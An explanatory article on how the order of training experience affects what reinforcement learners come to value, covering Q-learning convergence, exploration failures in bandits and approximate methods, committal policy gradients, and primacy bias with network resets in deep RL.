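# How the order of training experience shapes the values a reinforcement learner acquires

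## Reward, learned value and when order should not matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward). Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs and robots, and psychologists and neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to model how animals learn.

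A programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, often in a few lines of code, but the agent has to learn from experience which situations are worth getting into. Two agents with the same rule can have different histories. One might meet the hard tasks first, while another has a run of bad luck in its first hour. The question is whether those histories have a lasting effect on what the agents pursue, or whether the reward rule alone determines it.

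Suppose a cleaning robot starts every run at a junction. If it turns left, it enters a slightly dusty room and gets a reward of 1, and the run ends. If it turns right, it enters a bare corridor and gets 0. From the corridor it can go forward into a very dusty room, where it gets a reward of 5 and the run ends.

The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the numbers 1, 0 and 5 to these events. The *policy* is the robot's way of choosing an action in each state, for instance "turn left at the junction". The *learned value function* is the robot's estimate of how much future reward a state or an action leads to. Reward and value can differ widely for the same action. Turning right earns nothing immediately, but it has a high value because of the reward that follows.

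The value of turning right depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent scales down reward for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning right is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and turning left is worth 1. The robot doesn't start out with these true values. It chooses by its estimates, so history can have a lasting effect on its choices only through errors in those estimates.

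### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, is among the simplest ways to close that gap. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state and an action. After each step it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

- s is the state the agent was in, and a is the action it took there.
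- r is the reward it received, and s′ is the state it arrived in.
- max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest current estimate among the actions b available in s′.
- γ is the discount factor.
- α is the step size, between 0 and 1, which sets how far the entry moves.

The quantity r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) is the target, and the bracketed term is the difference between the target and the old estimate. Because the target itself contains an estimate, the order of updates can affect what the robot learns. Suppose the robot's table starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the robot has two experiences: turning right at the junction, and going forward from the corridor. If it processes the corridor step first, the entry for "forward" rises to 2.5, and the entry for "right" then rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.5 = 1.125. If it processes the junction step first, "right" stays at 0, because the table's entries for the corridor are still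 zero. A difference like this, which comes only from the order of the same experiences, is an *order effect*.

The difference caused by order shrinks with repetition. If the robot repeats the same two experiences, always in the same order, the entry for "right" is about 4.47 for one order and 4.45 for the other after ten passes, and both are approaching 4.5.

### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that this fading is general. Suppose the environment has finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state-action pair. Suppose also that it tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the successive step sizes for each pair, α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on, satisfy

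α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

Then, with probability 1, every entry converges to Q*(s, a), the true value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. The condition on the sum of the steps keeps them large enough in total to overcome any starting value. The condition on the sum of their squares makes them shrink fast enough for noise to average out. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions. With those steps, an entry is the average of its starting value and every target so far, so after 99 tries the starting value has a weight of 1/100.

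The proof uses a card game that helps explain why early experience loses influence. Each card records one experience, and the cards are stacked in order with the newest on top. The bottom card holds the table's starting values. A player in some state picks an action and searches down the deck for a card that matches both. At each match, the player tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state it records and continues the game with only the cards beneath. On tails, the search continues. Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-table after n experiences holds exactly the best scores available in this game with n cards. As the deck grows, a player starting at the top becomes less likely to reach the oldest cards within any given number of moves, and discounting makes the moves after that count for little.

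The theorem places no condition on the order of experiences. They need not be consecutive, so one step can end in one state and the next can begin in another. The limit is also unique, because all optimal policies share the same Q*, even when several tie for best. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) has since provided a computer-checkable proof of convergence for the case in which the agent chooses its actions by a fixed policy. The mathematical result is therefore well established, but it concerns the limit of infinite experience, and in practice training always stops after a finite amount.

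### Path dependence

Sensitivity to history is called path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. They were writing about deep neural networks and were motivated by AI alignment, where an important question is whether early training can shape a system's later goals.

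They describe two extremes of path dependence. Under maximum path dependence, what a network learns early varies from run to run and persists to the end. Inspecting the model halfway through training would then be a good way to predict the finished model, even if it later became far more capable. Under minimum path dependence, repeated runs and similar set-ups give the same result, the order of learning makes no difference, and late training often replaces early structures with better ones. Table-based Q-learning has minimum path dependence when the conditions of the theorem hold.

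Hebbar and Hubinger took no firm position on where real networks fall. They also warned that the term covers several properties that may not occur together, including variation between runs, sensitivity to small changes in the set-up, and how long the effects of early interventions last. For example, a learner could give different results on every run and still lose most of what it learned early, which would make it hard to place on a single scale.

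### Options the agent stops trying

In practice, the first of the theorem's conditions to fail is that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this condition is strong, but say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. An entry that the agent never updates keeps its starting value permanently.

This can easily happen to the robot. Suppose it goes left once and right once, updating its table as it moves. Its estimate for "left" is then 0.5 and its estimate for "right" is 0, because the reward in the far room has so far changed only the corridor's entry in the table. If the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate, it never turns right again. Bad luck in a first trial can have the same effect on a learner with only two options.

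The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the highest-valued action most of the time and picks an action at random with a small probability ε. In a finite environment that lets the agent reach every state, this satisfies the theorem's condition on visits, but it can take a very long time. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) includes an example in which the time depends on the starting table. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, a table of zeros is pessimistic, and the experience the agent needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the rewards are reshaped so that the same zeros are optimistic, untried actions look better than tried ones and the agent explores efficiently.

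The robot's belief that "right" is worth 0 is an *estimation error*, which is a learned value that is wrong about a situation the agent could meet in training. Further relevant experience would correct it, but whether the agent gets that experience depends on what it does.

### Situations that share parameters

Most interesting tasks have too many states for a table, so engineers instead use a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network. An update for one state then shifts the estimates for others. Watkins and Dayan noted that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table. Later work has found that the same task can have several stable end points.

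Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, built an example small enough to check by hand. From a start state, going left leads through state B and then D and earns 0 in total, while going right leads through C and then E and earns 2. A crude approximation forces B and E to share one value, and C and D to share another. The learning procedure alternates between fitting the values to the states that the current policy visits and switching the policy to whichever action is better according to those values ("greedification").

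| State | True value | Estimate if the agent goes left | Estimate if the agent goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (left, first stop) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D (left, second stop) | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| C (right, first stop) | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| E (right, second stop) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

At the start state the agent compares B with C. An agent that goes left has accurate values for B and D, but C has inherited D's −1, so left looks better and the agent keeps going left. An agent that goes right has accurate values for C and E, compares 2 with −1, and keeps going right. Each policy therefore produces values that favour it. The reward function is identical in both cases, and chance plays no part. If the initial policy goes right with a probability of more than one quarter, the agent ends up going right for ever; otherwise it ends up going left for ever.

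Young and Sutton then ran Q-learning and two related algorithms on this task, 30 times each from random starting parameters. Each algorithm reached both end points across its runs, although some runs of one algorithm seemed to settle at neither. When they tested a small neural network with two hidden units, many runs first approached the inferior policy, but every run eventually reached the better one. Young and Sutton could not tell whether this was a general feature of such networks or a quirk of their set-up. The result limits the example, because a network trained for long enough may still leave an inferior policy that is a stable end point in theory.

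They also constructed a task with a single end point, the worse of the two policies. The agent reliably ends up there from any start, so its final policy does not depend on its history, and a bad outcome alone is not evidence of path dependence.

Q-learning with linear approximation can settle on a wrong solution even when the approximation can represent the true Q-function exactly. Mehta and Meyn (2026) show this in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, using an environment with two states and two actions, and an approximation with two parameters. The agent mostly takes the action with the lowest estimated cost, with a little exploration. Mehta and Meyn proved that under certain conditions a second stable solution can exist alongside the correct one, and then found a numerical example. They ran Q-learning 500 times from one starting point, chosen so that the runs would divide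 about equally, and roughly half went to each solution.

In one of the two states, the wrong solution overestimates the cost of the better action at about 8.5, when the true cost is 2.9. An agent at that solution rarely takes the action, so it rarely gathers the evidence that would change the estimate.

*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) explains such traps geometrically. It divides the space of parameter settings into regions according to which policy looks best. Within a region, the agent's behaviour and the distribution of data it collects stay the same, so its updates pull the parameters towards a single point. If that point lies inside the region, the parameters can settle there, even if the policy is poor. If it lies in another region, the parameters cross the border, and both the agent's behaviour and the pull change. At some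 borders the pulls on the two sides oppose each other, and the agent switches between two policies indefinitely. In one of the paper's examples, three runs began from the same parameters, close to the best policy. One converged to the best policy, one converged to a worse policy, and one kept oscillating between two worse policies.

With a table the regions still exist, but Gopalan and Thoppe show that the updates in all of them pull towards the true values, so no such traps form. The exploration rate, ε, also matters. In a one-state example, Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, found that varying ε alone changed whether the problem had no solution, one solution or several.

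### Situations absent from training

Even a perfect learner gets no evidence about situations that never come up. Suppose the cleaning robot trains only in buildings where the very dusty room lies behind a blue door. An estimate that attaches value to dust predicts the same rewards in every run as one that attaches value to blue doors, and it produces the same behaviour. In a building where the blue door leads to a clean room and the dust lies elsewhere, a robot with the first estimate would head for the dust, while a robot with the second would head for the blue door.

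The reward function is still well defined in the new building, where it rewards the removal of dust, but the robot never received that information. No amount of further training in the old buildings would supply it, so this is not an estimation error. A disagreement between trained agents about situations that training left open is a *generalisation difference*. Researchers speak of *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that merely coincided with reward in training, as the robot does when it heads efficiently for the blue door.

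Better exploration, more data or a larger network can remove an estimation error, but resolving a generalisation difference requires new situations in training or some reason to expect the learning method to favour one reading over the other. If order influences which reading the agent adopts, that influence could persist even when the agent performs perfectly on every training task.

It isn't always obvious which kind an experiment shows. Young and Sutton point out that estimates for states the current policy rarely visits can be essentially arbitrary. Such a state looks much like one that training left out, but the two can be distinguished by whether the agent could have reached the state. In their example, state C was one action away, so the −1 is an estimation error, even if it is stable.

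### Order, chance and choice of data

Two agents with the same reward function can differ for reasons unrelated to order, such as chance. A *random seed* is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the network's initial weights and the episodes it samples. Mehta and Meyn's 500 runs shared their task, algorithm and starting parameters but still reached different outcomes. Each run drew its own experiences at random, and nobody deliberately changed their order. The result shows path dependence, but it is not evidence that a designer could steer the outcome by reordering the experiences.

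Another reason is the content of training. A *curriculum* is a deliberate choice of which tasks an agent trains on and in what order, so a comparison of two curricula can mix the effect of the tasks with the effect of their order. If one agent practises on small mazes before large ones while another sees only large ones, any difference between them could come from the order or from the small mazes themselves. A clean test of order gives both agents the same experiences in the same amounts, reverses the sequence for one of them, and repeats the comparison over many seeds so that the gap between orders can be compared with the ordinary variation between runs.

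That standard is hard to meet when the agent chooses its own actions. An experimenter can fix the sequence of tasks, but the experiences within each task depend on what the agent does there, and the two agents already behave differently after the first task.

The size of the order effect also depends on when it is measured. The robot's two processing orders gave values of 1.125 and 0 after one pass, but nearly equal values after ten.

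### Agents that produce their own data

When a model learns from a fixed dataset, its early mistakes do not change which examples it sees next. The engineer can shuffle the examples and train on all of them again. Order may still affect such a model, but its mistakes do not prevent it from seeing the examples that could correct them.

A reinforcement learner usually has no such protection, because its estimates determine its actions, its actions determine what it experiences, and that experience updates its estimates. If it undervalues an action early on, it collects less data about that action. This loop occurs in the robot that stops turning right, the agent that never returns to state C, and the runs stuck with a cost estimate of 8.5.

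When Mehta and Meyn replaced the agent's own choices in their example with purely random ones, which took no account of its estimates, the wrong solution disappeared and only the correct one remained. So in that environment, the second end point depended on the agent steering its own data collection. They don't present this as advice, and in another of their examples a fixed random policy makes Q-learning unstable or leaves it with no solution to find. Young and Sutton also raise the practical objection that a fixed way of behaving can limit how good the final policy gets.

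Algorithms differ in how closely their learning is tied to the agent's own behaviour. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, distinguish off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn about actions other than those the agent takes, from on-policy methods, which learn strictly from the behaviour they carry out. An off-policy learner can in principle explore by behaving one way while learning the value of behaving another way. Any proof that an on-policy learner converges has to specify how the agent explores.

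Many modern agents weaken the feedback loop with a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which the agent repeatedly draws training data. Drawing at random breaks up the original order of events, so a recent run of similar events does not dominate the next few updates. The buffer still contains only experience produced by the agent's own earlier policies. Gopalan and Thoppe's three diverging runs all used a replay buffer.

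Watkins and Dayan had already noted in 1992 that each replay of an old experience biases learning towards the sample of rewards and outcomes the agent happened to collect. If the agent replays the same experiences without limit, it learns the best policy for that sample, which may not be the best policy for the environment.

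## A learner that abandons an option after early bad luck

An agent that collects its own data can acquire a lasting wrong preference even when it has only two options and no need to plan ahead. Researchers call such problems multi-armed bandits, after the slot machine. Each option is an "arm", and the agent learns about an arm's rewards only by pulling it.

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 1, and option B gives 0 or 3 with equal chance. B is the better choice because its reward averages 1.5. The learner tries each option once. From then on it takes whichever option has the higher average reward so far, and if the averages are equal it takes B. Researchers call a learner *greedy* if it always takes the option that currently looks best.

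### The same payouts in two orders

Suppose two learners draw B's payouts from stacks of cards that differ only in the order of the first two cards. One stack begins 0, 3 and the other begins 3, 0.

The learner with the first stack draws 0 from B. Its average is now 0 for B and 1 for A, so it takes A. A gives 1 again, so A's average stays at 1, and B's stays at 0 because the learner has not drawn from it again. Neither average can change after that, so this learner takes A forever.

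The learner with the second stack draws 3, so it takes B again and draws 0. Its average for B is now 1.5, which is still above 1. Unless a later run of low draws brings that average below 1, the learner keeps taking B and its estimate approaches the true value.

The cards 0 and 3 average 1.5 in either order. If both learners had to draw two cards before choosing, they would have the same estimate and make the same choice. Order matters here only because one learner stops after the first card, so the order also determines how much of the stack each learner sees. In an ordinary training run, the random seed determines which learner gets which stack.

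### How many learners give up on B

Drawing a 3 first does not fully protect a learner. One that draws 3, 0, 0, 0 has an average of 0.75 and switches to A permanently. To count every such case, keep a running score for each learner:

score = 3 × (number of wins) − (number of pulls of B)

The score starts at 0, rises by 2 with each win and falls by 1 with each loss. B's average is at least 1 exactly when the score is zero or more, so the learner abandons B the first time the score falls below zero.

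Let r be the chance that this ever happens. There are two cases for the first draw:

- With probability 1/2 the learner draws 0. The score is −1 and the learner has already given up.
- With probability 1/2 the learner draws 3 and the score is 2. Losses lower the score one point at a time, so to reach −1 it has to drop a level three times: from 2 to 1, from 1 to 0 and from 0 to −1. The chance of ever dropping one level is r wherever the score stands, so the chance of all three drops is r³.

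Together these give

r = 1/2 + r³/2

which rearranges to (r − 1)(r² + r − 1) = 0. The positive solutions are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A value of 1 would mean that every learner gives up. That cannot be right, because the score rises by half a point per draw on average, so some learners' scores climb away and never fall below zero. The answer is therefore about 62%.

Most learners that abandon the option do so early. Half of all learners abandon it after one draw, another 6% after the fourth, and about 60% have done so by the tenth. All the learners have the same reward function, options and learning rule, yet 62% end up preferring A and 38% B.

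### Why underestimates last

The first draw from B is equally likely to be 1.5 too low or 1.5 too high. A learner that overestimates B keeps drawing, and the new draws pull its average down towards the true value of 1.5, while a learner that underestimates B stops drawing and keeps the error. Averaged over all learners, the long-run estimate of B is about 0.67, less than half the true value, even though every draw is a fair sample.

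Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid won't afterwards sit on a cold one either. They showed that learning by repeating what has worked is biased against risky and novel options. In the worked example, A always pays the same amount, so early trials of it can't mislead the learner. If B paid exactly 1.5 every time, no learner would abandon it. The reward function contains no penalty for risk, though someone who watched 62% of the learners choose a sure 1 over a gamble worth 1.5 might conclude that it does.

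The bias also arises when a learner samples an option less after early bad luck but doesn't abandon it. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. Payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the first two samples average +1, the ten extra samples dilute them, and the expected final average is 1/6. If they average −1, the single extra sample leaves an expected final average of −2/3. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end with an average below zero.

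Bayesian learners, who weigh each sample by how informative it is, are only partly protected from the effects of early bad luck. Denrell proves that their beliefs are right on average across the whole population. But if they take more samples when their first impression is good, and the payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, most of them still end up with an estimate below the mean of their prior.

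Denrell also notes that the bias disappears as samples accumulate. The error is permanent only if the learner stops sampling the option, or samples it so rarely that the total number of tries stays finite.

### When giving up is the best policy

The greedy learner ignores the value of information, but a learner that plans perfectly can also fail. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied such a learner: a seller who chooses among a finite set of prices without knowing how customers will respond, and who discounts future profit. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy is not, in general, certain to learn the truth eventually. Economists came to call this failure incomplete learning.

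In a variant of the two-option problem, the learner knows that A always gives a reward of 1, and that B is either the good option described above or a dud that always gives 0. It initially considers the two possibilities equally likely, and its discount factor is 0.9. A single reward of 3 would prove that B is good, and the learner would then gain an extra 0.5 per step on average by choosing B. Trying B again is therefore worthwhile only while the probability that B is good exceeds about 27%. That probability is 33% after one zero and 20% after two, so the best possible policy is to abandon B permanently after two zeros. A good B produces two zeros in a row a quarter of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner abandons B only after five zeros, which happens with a good B about 3% of the time. A higher discount factor makes this mistake rarer, but any discounting leaves some chance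 of it.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a more general class of problems and found that complete learning is optimal in only some of them. Whether incomplete learning counts as a failure depends on the objective. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, distinguishes a research tradition that prioritizes identifying the better arm from two others that balance that knowledge against the rewards earned while learning.

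Learning can also stop while the agent is still collecting data. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so sales at that price don't reveal which is true. They show that a seller who always charges the price that looks most profitable for the next customer can settle at such a price and stay uncertain indefinitely. Similarly, Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, found that when a learner treats its current estimate as correct, the estimate settles with positive probability at an uninformative value that can differ from the true one.

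A small amount of self-interested exploration does not solve the problem either. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a series of users who share all their results. Each user makes a fixed number of choices between two arms, with a small penalty for each choice, and plans them optimally, so an early choice can inform a later one. However large that fixed number is, every instance of this model has a positive probability that the users collectively give up on the better arm. This holds whether users care about their total reward, their best outcome or their worst, because none of them explores for the benefit of later users.

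### Policies that commit too early

The learners described so far compare estimates of each option's reward. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of actions directly, making actions followed by high reward more likely. Most versions first subtract a reference number, called the baseline, from the reward, so an action becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

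Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that the baseline can determine whether the agent ever settles on the better option. In their simplest example, one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. The agent pulls the good arm with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter. It learns by natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger updates after improbable actions:

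- After the good arm, θ ← θ + α(1 − b)/p.
- After the bad arm, θ ← θ + αb/(1 − p).

Here α is the step size and b is the baseline. If b is −1, even a reward of 0 is above the baseline, so each pull of the bad arm makes the next one more likely. With α = 1 and even odds at the start, one pull of the bad arm raises its probability from 50% to 88%, a second raises it to 96% and a third to more than 98%. The agent has about a 41% chance of never pulling the good arm.

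Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a baseline of −1, they ran 100 agents for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of agents that settled on the bad arm rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* proves a similar pattern for a related learning rule. With a constant step size, there is a positive chance of ending on the wrong arm, and that chance goes to zero as the step size does.

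The agent goes wrong because it reinforces whatever it happened to do first. Its payouts are never misleading, unlike those in the hot stove effect. A baseline between 0 and 1 would prevent the problem, since both updates would then push θ upwards, but a suitable baseline is harder to choose in advance when there are more arms. When three arms pay 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimises noise in the updates can fall below 0.7 and leave the agent stuck on the second-best arm. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization (2023)* shows that using the agent's current expected reward as the baseline can guarantee convergence to the best policy.

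Chung and colleagues found the same tendency in a grid of four rooms, where the agent had to pass through rooms with goals worth 0.3 or 0.6 to reach one worth 1. Agents with low baselines tended to get stuck on inferior policies, and those with the lowest reached no goal within the time limit. Every update used the exact values of actions under the agent's current policy, so estimation errors did not cause the agents to get stuck.

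Ordinary policy gradient is safer in theory. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that it converges to the best option in a bandit even with a constant learning rate, because its updates cannot shrink any option's probability faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the guarantee to any learning rate.

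The 1/t limit matters because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the agent keeps returning to every action. If the probabilities fell like 1/t², their sum would stay below 1.65, and the agent might try an action once or twice and then never again. But the guarantee concerns the long run, and Chung and colleagues found that in practice an agent using the ordinary method with a negative baseline could remain stuck near the worse policy.

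### Continued exploration and its cost

In the worked example, ε-greedy exploration is enough to remove the lasting difference. If the learner picks an option at random on a tenth of its steps, it draws from B at least once every 20 steps on average, however low its estimate of B. A learner whose first draw was 0 needs about 3.2 more draws on average, or about 65 steps at that rate, to bring its estimate of B back up to 1. With enough time, every learner's estimate of B approaches 1.5 and every learner comes to prefer B, as the convergence theorem for Q-learning predicts.

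The drawback is that the learner keeps trying A after it has learned that B is better. It takes A on 5% of steps and loses 0.5 units of reward each time, or about 25 per 1,000 steps. Greedy learners lose far more on average, about 309 per 1,000 steps, because 62% of them are stuck with A.

The learner could also do all its exploring at the start. If it must draw from B 10 times before it becomes greedy, the share of learners that settle permanently on A falls from 62% to about 24%. With 100 compulsory draws, it falls below one in a thousand. But the learner would also have to make those 100 draws if B were the worse option.

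A learner that gradually explores less loses less reward than one that explores at a constant rate, provided the rate doesn't fall too quickly. *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* explains that in 1985 Lai and Robbins found a method whose total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, and showed that no method that performs reasonably on every problem can improve on it. The loss is larger when the options are close in value, because it takes more samples to tell them apart.

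Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient converges with any bounded baseline if the learner selects actions using a separate exploration policy and corrects for the difference between that policy and its own. The exploration policy's minimum probability for each action may decline over time, but more slowly than 1/√t.

Denrell and March describe a less direct remedy. A learner is also more willing to try risky and new options if it learns more slowly or less precisely, or recalls past results less reliably. But it is then more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

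### Many options and irreversible mistakes

Exploration becomes much harder to guarantee as the number of options grows. With 1,000 arms and the same 10% rate of random choice, the learner tries each arm that looks bad about once in 10,000 steps. Exploration is even harder to guarantee when a reward depends on a sequence of choices. Suppose the learner must make ten correct moves in a row, each a choice between two actions, and it currently prefers the wrong action every time. It makes all ten correct moves with probability 0.05¹⁰, about once in ten trillion attempts.

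Having many options can also help a greedy learner. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits (2021)* describes how the learner gets "free" exploration, since it can discard disappointing arms and still find another that is nearly as good as the best. This protects its reward but does not make its preferences consistent. Two runs could earn almost the same amount while settling on different arms and keeping wrong estimates of the ones they discarded.

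An irreversible mistake prevents further sampling. Suppose each time a robot tries an option, it has a 1% chance of being destroyed. It has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries, and if it keeps trying indefinitely, it will certainly be destroyed. A robot that avoids the option stays intact but gets no direct experience that could correct a wrong estimate of the option's value. Early bad luck alone could make the estimate wrong, even if the robot isn't deliberately avoiding experiences that would change its values. To correct the error safely, it would need another source of information, such as a simulator or the records of other robots.

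## Deep reinforcement learning agents overtrained on their first data

The two-option learner kept its wrong estimate because it stopped collecting the evidence that would have corrected it. An agent that uses a neural network may have such evidence in its replay buffer, train on it many times and still not learn from it.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named this failure *primacy bias*, which they define as "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process". A network overfits when it matches a small sample so closely that what it learns doesn't carry over to other data.

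### 100,000 updates on 100 transitions

The priming experiment used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. SAC trains two kinds of neural network. The critic estimates the value of each action in each state, and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimated values. After every step, the agent stores the state, action, reward and next state as a transition in the replay buffer. It then updates both networks on a random batch of transitions from the buffer.

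The *replay ratio* is the number of updates the agent makes for each new step. With a higher ratio, the agent learns more from the same experience, which is useful when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a physical robot. By default, SAC makes one update per step.

Nikishin and colleagues trained two agents on quadruped-run, a task in which a simulated four-legged body has to run. They trained one normally. They paused the other after its first 100 transitions, updated it 100,000 times on those transitions alone, and then resumed normal training. They call this *heavy priming*. With batches of 256, a common size, the agent would process each of its first 100 transitions about 256,000 times before collecting any more data.

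After almost a million new transitions, the primed agent had still not recovered, although it had the same task, reward function and algorithm as the normal agent. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose to train an agent this way, so the experiment shows that overtraining on early data can do lasting damage, but not how often it does. The primed agent also received 100,000 extra updates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order.

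### The same data in a fresh network

The second experiment used a less extreme agent, which made nine updates per step from the start and performed poorly on quadruped-run. Nikishin and colleagues then created a new agent of the same design, with freshly initialised networks, and gave it the failing agent's replay buffer as its starting data. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The result is an average over ten runs.

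At the handover, both agents had the same reward function, algorithm and stored data, but their networks had different parameters. The first agent's networks had learned from the data as it arrived, starting with a handful of early transitions, while the new agent's networks could draw on the whole collection from their first update. So an agent's complete experience and reward function do not determine what it has learned to value, because the schedule on which it trained on that experience also matters.

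The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of order, because the new agent soon began to collect its own, better data, and the two agents had made different numbers of updates on the shared buffer. But it rules out the explanation that applied to the two-option learner, since the failing agent had already gathered enough data to do well.

Nikishin and colleagues found a similar case in a task where the agent must swing up a pole and gets a reward only for success. One agent made no progress, although about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal. It had explored well enough to find the reward, but its critic stayed stuck at a useless solution.

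Such failures came from the agent's early training, not from unlucky initial weights. Nikishin and colleagues tested this by resetting some layers of an agent's networks to their exact initial weights while keeping the replay buffer. The agent did almost as well as one whose layers were reset to new random weights.

### Resets and how much they help

These results suggested a simple remedy called a *reset*, which re-initialises part or all of an agent's networks during training but keeps the experience stored in its buffer. The agent's performance collapses at first, then usually recovers within a few thousand steps because the buffer still holds all its experience. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied the buffer as well, the agent had to learn almost from scratch each time.

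They tested resets on three algorithms. For SPR, which plays Atari video games, they reset only the final layer. For SAC, which controls simulated bodies from measurements such as joint positions, they reset the networks entirely. For DrQ, which does the same kind of task from camera images, they reset the last three of seven layers. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. The maximum score on the control tasks is 1,000.

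| Algorithm | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 10 control tasks | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks | 569 | 762 |

The evidence is weaker for SAC than for the other two, because its 95% confidence intervals overlap (389 to 609 without resets, 549 to 753 with them). The table also gives each method's best result over several settings, so the two SAC scores come from different replay ratios. The effect of the replay ratio is clearer when the other settings stay the same:

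| SAC updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets lowered the average score, although the confidence intervals overlap here too. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled it. For SAC, then, primacy bias is mainly a problem of intensive training on limited data, and an agent at the default setting may show little of it.

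The effect also depends on the task. In cheetah-run, where a simulated two-legged animal must run, SAC succeeded consistently without resets even at 32 updates per step, and resets brought no major benefit. In hopper-hop and humanoid-run, the agent recovered from each reset and then surpassed its earlier performance. On Atari, resets more than doubled SPR's average score in Demon Attack, from 1,292 to 2,778, but lowered it in Battle Zone from 10,874 to 8,821.

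Standard protections against overfitting did not work as well. In the heavy priming experiment, Nikishin and colleagues tried L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, at eleven different strengths, and the agent did not recover with any of them.

### Why uniform replay favours old data

An agent trains more often on old transitions than on new ones when it draws every transition in its replay buffer with the same probability, because the old ones have been in the buffer for longer. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) worked out the size of this imbalance in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*.

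Let β be the number of transitions the agent draws for each new step, which is the replay ratio multiplied by the batch size. When the buffer holds i transitions, the agent draws each of them β/i times on average. A transition that arrives at step t and stays until the final step N therefore has an expected number of draws of

β × [ 1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N ]

For the first transition, this sum lies between ln N and ln N + 1, so the number of times that transition is drawn grows logarithmically with the length of training. For a later transition t, the sum is close to ln(N/t).

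In a run of a million steps with one update per step and batches of 256, the average transition gets 256 draws. The first transition gets about 3,700, one from the halfway point gets about 177, and one from the 90% point gets about 27. The first tenth of the agent's experience receives a third of all the draws, and the last tenth receives about 0.5%.

Much of this imbalance arises very early. If updates begin at the first step, the first transition gets more than half of its draws within the first 1,000 steps, while the buffer is almost empty. This mild version of heavy priming happens in ordinary training. Raising the replay ratio multiplies all of these draw counts, which fits the pattern in the SAC results.

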